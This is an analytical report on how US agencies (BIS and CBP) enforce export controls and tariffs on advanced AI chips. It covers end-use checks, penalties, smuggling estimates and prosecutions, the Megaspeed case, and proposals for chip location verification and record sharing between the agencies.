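The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. After the goods ship, BIS specialists select some shipments to check, and an officer posted abroad visits the buyer to see whether the goods are there and being used as declared. If the officer finds a violation or cannot complete the visit, BIS is supposed to put the buyer on a watch list or open an investigation.

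BIS made 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, including 54 before shipment. Its roughly 25 officers stationed abroad carried out about 88 percent of them, or about 65 each on average. Those checks covered every kind of controlled product, from machine tools to servers.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined the 642 checks that BIS ordered on goods sent to China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. That was about one check for every 14,600 of the 9.35 million exports, but the ratio makes coverage look worse than it was, because most of those exports needed no licence and BIS selects risky ones to check. BIS's handling of the checks is more worrying. It had left 99 of them open, including 23 that officers had never carried out, and its managers learned of this backlog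 from the auditors. For 13 checks with unsatisfactory results, BIS had not put the Chinese parties on its watch list.

Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress that enforcement staff were "spread too thin". He asked to increase the enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, positions from 299 to 669, and overseas officers from 25 to 65. The administration requested $450 million for BIS as a whole, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*. The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans offer $414.2 million in *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

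Commerce moved BIS agents to Secretary Lutnick's personal security detail, three or four at a time, according to *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), an article on the partisan site RedState that relays reporting by The Atlantic. Commerce acknowledged temporary assignments and cited threats against Lutnick. The reassignments involved about 2 percent of BIS's special agents, who number fewer than 200. Former officials told CBS News that up to 50 skilled employees had left in 18 months. Those departures probably did more damage, since they included specialists in chips and enforcement.

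Penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. A few cases account for most of the civil fines. Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, paid $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties that BIS imposed in 2025. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* calls the $258 million imposed early in fiscal year 2026 a record pace, but $252 million of that came from Applied Materials, a maker of chipmaking equipment, whose case, like Cadence's, did not involve accelerators.

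BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*. Its enforcement chief told Congress that such fines do not deter violators, according to testimony published by the Commerce Department (2026). Prices in China support his claim. Suppose a dealer buys a server for $300,000 and sells it there for $900,000, the unofficial price quoted in late October. The gain is $600,000 and the largest fine is $1.8 million, so smuggling is profitable on average unless the chance of that fine is above one in three. The threat of up to 20 years in prison is a further deterrent, but only for people American prosecutors can reach.

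| | CBP, on imports | BIS, on exports |
|---|---|---|
| First check | The importer's declaration at entry | The licence application, if the sale needs one |
| Later check | Audit of records in the United States | Visit to the buyer abroad |
| Later checks in fiscal 2025 | 465 | 1,786 |
| Money recovered | $235.5 million from audits, fiscal 2025 | $324 million in penalties, calendar 2025 |
| Hardest thing to see | How the buyer uses the goods | Who has the goods after a resale |

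### Estimates and prosecutions of chip smuggling

Nobody counts smuggled accelerators, so every total is an estimate. In 2025 the think tank CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because CNAS relied on scattered evidence such as press reports. If the middle estimate is right, smuggling brought in chips on the same scale as Huawei's own production, which Kessler put at no more than 200,000 in 2025, and the smuggled chips were generally better.

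Criminal cases provide a rough check on the CNAS range. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of its servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. At $300,000 for a server with eight accelerators, that would be about 8,300 servers and 67,000 accelerators, though the true number depends on the price and model of the servers. If the allegations are accurate, this one scheme moved almost as many accelerators as the roughly 80,000 that Nvidia sold to China under licence in its best quarter, and the lower end of the CNAS range looks too low.

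The government said in November that it had charged 17 defendants in six investigations, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 servers. At eight accelerators each, the servers would hold about 7,300. Prosecutions cover only the schemes that investigators found, so they give a loose minimum for the amount of smuggling and cannot show whether it is rising.

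### Megaspeed and Jensen Huang's testimony

Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, bought billions of dollars of Nvidia chips. American officials suspect that it diverted some of them to China or helped Chinese companies use them remotely. The officials have disclosed no charges, and Megaspeed said in November that it was examining its own export practices, according to *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

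A case can move slowly even when the buyer is known. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and BIS agents visited it with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, on 23 November 2026, 17 months after the visit. A trade expert told The Atlantic that the listing's wording may still let the company buy many types of AI chip. The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026) reports that Singapore's own investigation continues.

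Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but that his company had complied with the export rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Nvidia sells to computer makers, who sell to data centres and cloud companies, and Huang attributed the diversion to "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, 2026, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*).

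Huang also said that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and that Nvidia was still investigating. That is weak reassurance, because he testified that Nvidia put the company on its no-sale list after being unable to inspect some shipments. He said he first suspected diversion "around 2025", but also that he had learned of the Megaspeed investigation in 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'*. Senators pressed him on his past relationship with Alice Huang, an unrelated former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence officials reportedly suspect of working for China. China denies it, and Jensen Huang said he did not believe it.

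Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, gave evidence behind closed doors a day earlier. According to a House committee summary in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026), Kessler gave Teter permission to ask BIS enforcement officials about the Megaspeed case, but they replied that sharing such information would be "highly unusual". Kessler oversees both the licensing of Nvidia's sales and the investigation of its customers, so the investigators' independence matters a good deal.

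### Proposals to verify a chip's location

The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips sent abroad to come with a way to tell whether they have been diverted. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives Commerce a year to impose this requirement "to the maximum extent practicable", as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). Commerce could choose among mechanisms including site inspections, company attestations and location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

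A location signal can work by timing. A server at a known site sends the chip a message, and the chip answers with a reply that only its own secret key could produce. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back, so

distance ≤ 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

A chip that responds to a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds. A slow response does not establish where the chip is, because networks add delays, and even a fast one does not show who is renting the chip. Location checks would therefore complement the November rule on remote access rather than replace it.

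The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do the tracking. Nvidia weakened the objection on 30 November, when it announced that foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI computing, would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report processors' locations for US government audits. The software covers only some buyers, and a customer planning to divert chips could stop running it, though the missing reports would themselves be a warning sign.

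Rehman, who claims no legal training, objects that the bill counts "periodic" inspections as a sufficient mechanism, even though they give a dishonest buyer time to prepare. If BIS had to carry out or verify the inspections, the work would also fall on the same few overseas officers. Signals are easy to repeat, so they suit large numbers of chips better than inspections do.

Negotiators attached the bill and two others to the annual defence bill, and on 3 December they secured the last approval they needed, from Senator Tim Scott, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment from allied countries. Both chambers still had to pass the package, but the odds are good because Congress has passed a defence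 bill every year for half a century. A requirement enacted this month would bind Commerce by December 2027 and would do little about chips already exported.

### What customs entries could show

Importers have to classify every server, but customs entries do not provide a register of computing power. The codes that U.S. Customs and Border Protection created for the January duty sort goods by tariff treatment. They do not identify the site of an exempt data centre, and they group a Blackwell rack with an ordinary office server, so the records do not distinguish the more powerful chips that matter most.

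CBP could fix much of this by asking importers for three more facts: the number of accelerators, the TPP of each, and the address where the buyer will install them. Importers already need the TPP to choose a code for an accelerator. CBP would then have a reasonable record of accelerators arriving in the United States, but it would not cover later moves between sites or chips shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia. Huang's supply-chain problem lies almost entirely on routes that do not pass through American ports.

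### Whether the duty helps export control

For licensed sales to China, the duty and the testing rule together let officials compare the import record, laboratory certificate and export record for the same H200. The testing rule is responsible for most of this paper trail. CBP could collect the same information at a duty rate of zero, as it already does for goods outside the bands.

The 25 percent duty makes import records less reliable because it gives importers a reason to misdeclare chips. An importer that wrongly declares an eight-H200 server as outside the bands the duty covers, or as intended for an exempt use, saves $75,000, and the false entry hides the chips from anyone using the records to count them. Extending the duty to newer servers would make the records of nearly all imported AI hardware less reliable in the same way.

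The refusal of drawback also gives a distributor with a Canadian buyer good reason to ship H200s directly from Taiwan instead of through the United States. BIS still controls that sale, but it leaves no record at an American port.

A broad duty would also move some servers abroad permanently. CCIA estimates that it would put $180 billion of investment a year at risk. If only a tenth of that went to foreign sites, and 78 percent of that tenth paid for computing equipment, the spending would come to $14 billion a year, or about 47,000 servers at $300,000 each. By comparison, BIS made 1,840 checks worldwide last year, covering all products. Servers that a large American cloud company installs in Canada pose little risk, and most of the displaced investment might go to places like that. The danger comes from operators that rent servers to anyone, in countries where a visit takes months to arrange.

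### The extra work of a content duty

CBP still has to check the metal in some goods, and disputes remain over the content duty it stopped collecting in April 2026. The importer Express Fasteners is suing over CBP's instructions for valuing steel and aluminium content, arguing that the agency should have consulted the public first, according to Diaz Trade Law. If the court agrees, CBP might have to go through the same slow consultation to write its rules for valuing chips.

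A content duty on chips would spread CBP's auditors much more thinly. If 10,000 importers of cars, appliances and electronics owed the duty, and CBP used all 465 of its yearly audits on them, it would audit each company about once every 21 years, while the companies have to keep their records for only five.

CBP's auditors would make far better use of their time by closely checking companies that import AI servers than by testing claims about 40-cent chips in washing machines. CBP collected an average of about $506,000 per audit in fiscal year 2025. One false exemption on 100 H200 servers would avoid $7.5 million in duties, nearly 15 times as much, and relatively few companies import such servers.

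### Records the agencies could share

Enforcement of the two regimes already overlaps. Companies report both imports and exports through the Automated Commercial Environment, the system from which the inspector general took its export counts. BIS also runs Section 232 investigations, and its budget request includes $19.8 million for 40 analysts to work on them. BIS would help define a chip tariff, and it employs people who know how to calculate TPP and which buyers are suspect.

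Recording serial numbers would be the most useful addition. If importers recorded each accelerator's number when claiming the data centre exemption, a BIS officer who later found one in Malaysia could use the number to identify both a possible export violation and $7,500 of unpaid duty on a $30,000 chip. If the chip appeared on a licence application for China, CBP could collect the duty before the chip left the United States. The monthly reports that BIS now requires for some sales to Southeast Asia could also include serial numbers, which would cover chips that never pass through the United States.

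Location software could also help enforce the tariffs by giving CBP evidence that exempt servers stayed at the declared site. The Chip Security Act would require location verification only for chips abroad, so a U.S. operator would have to volunteer the data, perhaps in exchange for a simpler audit. The data would show where a server is but not whether its work qualifies for the exemption.

Both agencies hold this information under confidentiality rules, and they would need staff and software to compare it. The BIS system that tracks foreign checks cannot alert a supervisor when a check is overdue. BIS plans to replace the system, and the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General wants supervisors to monitor every check routinely until then.
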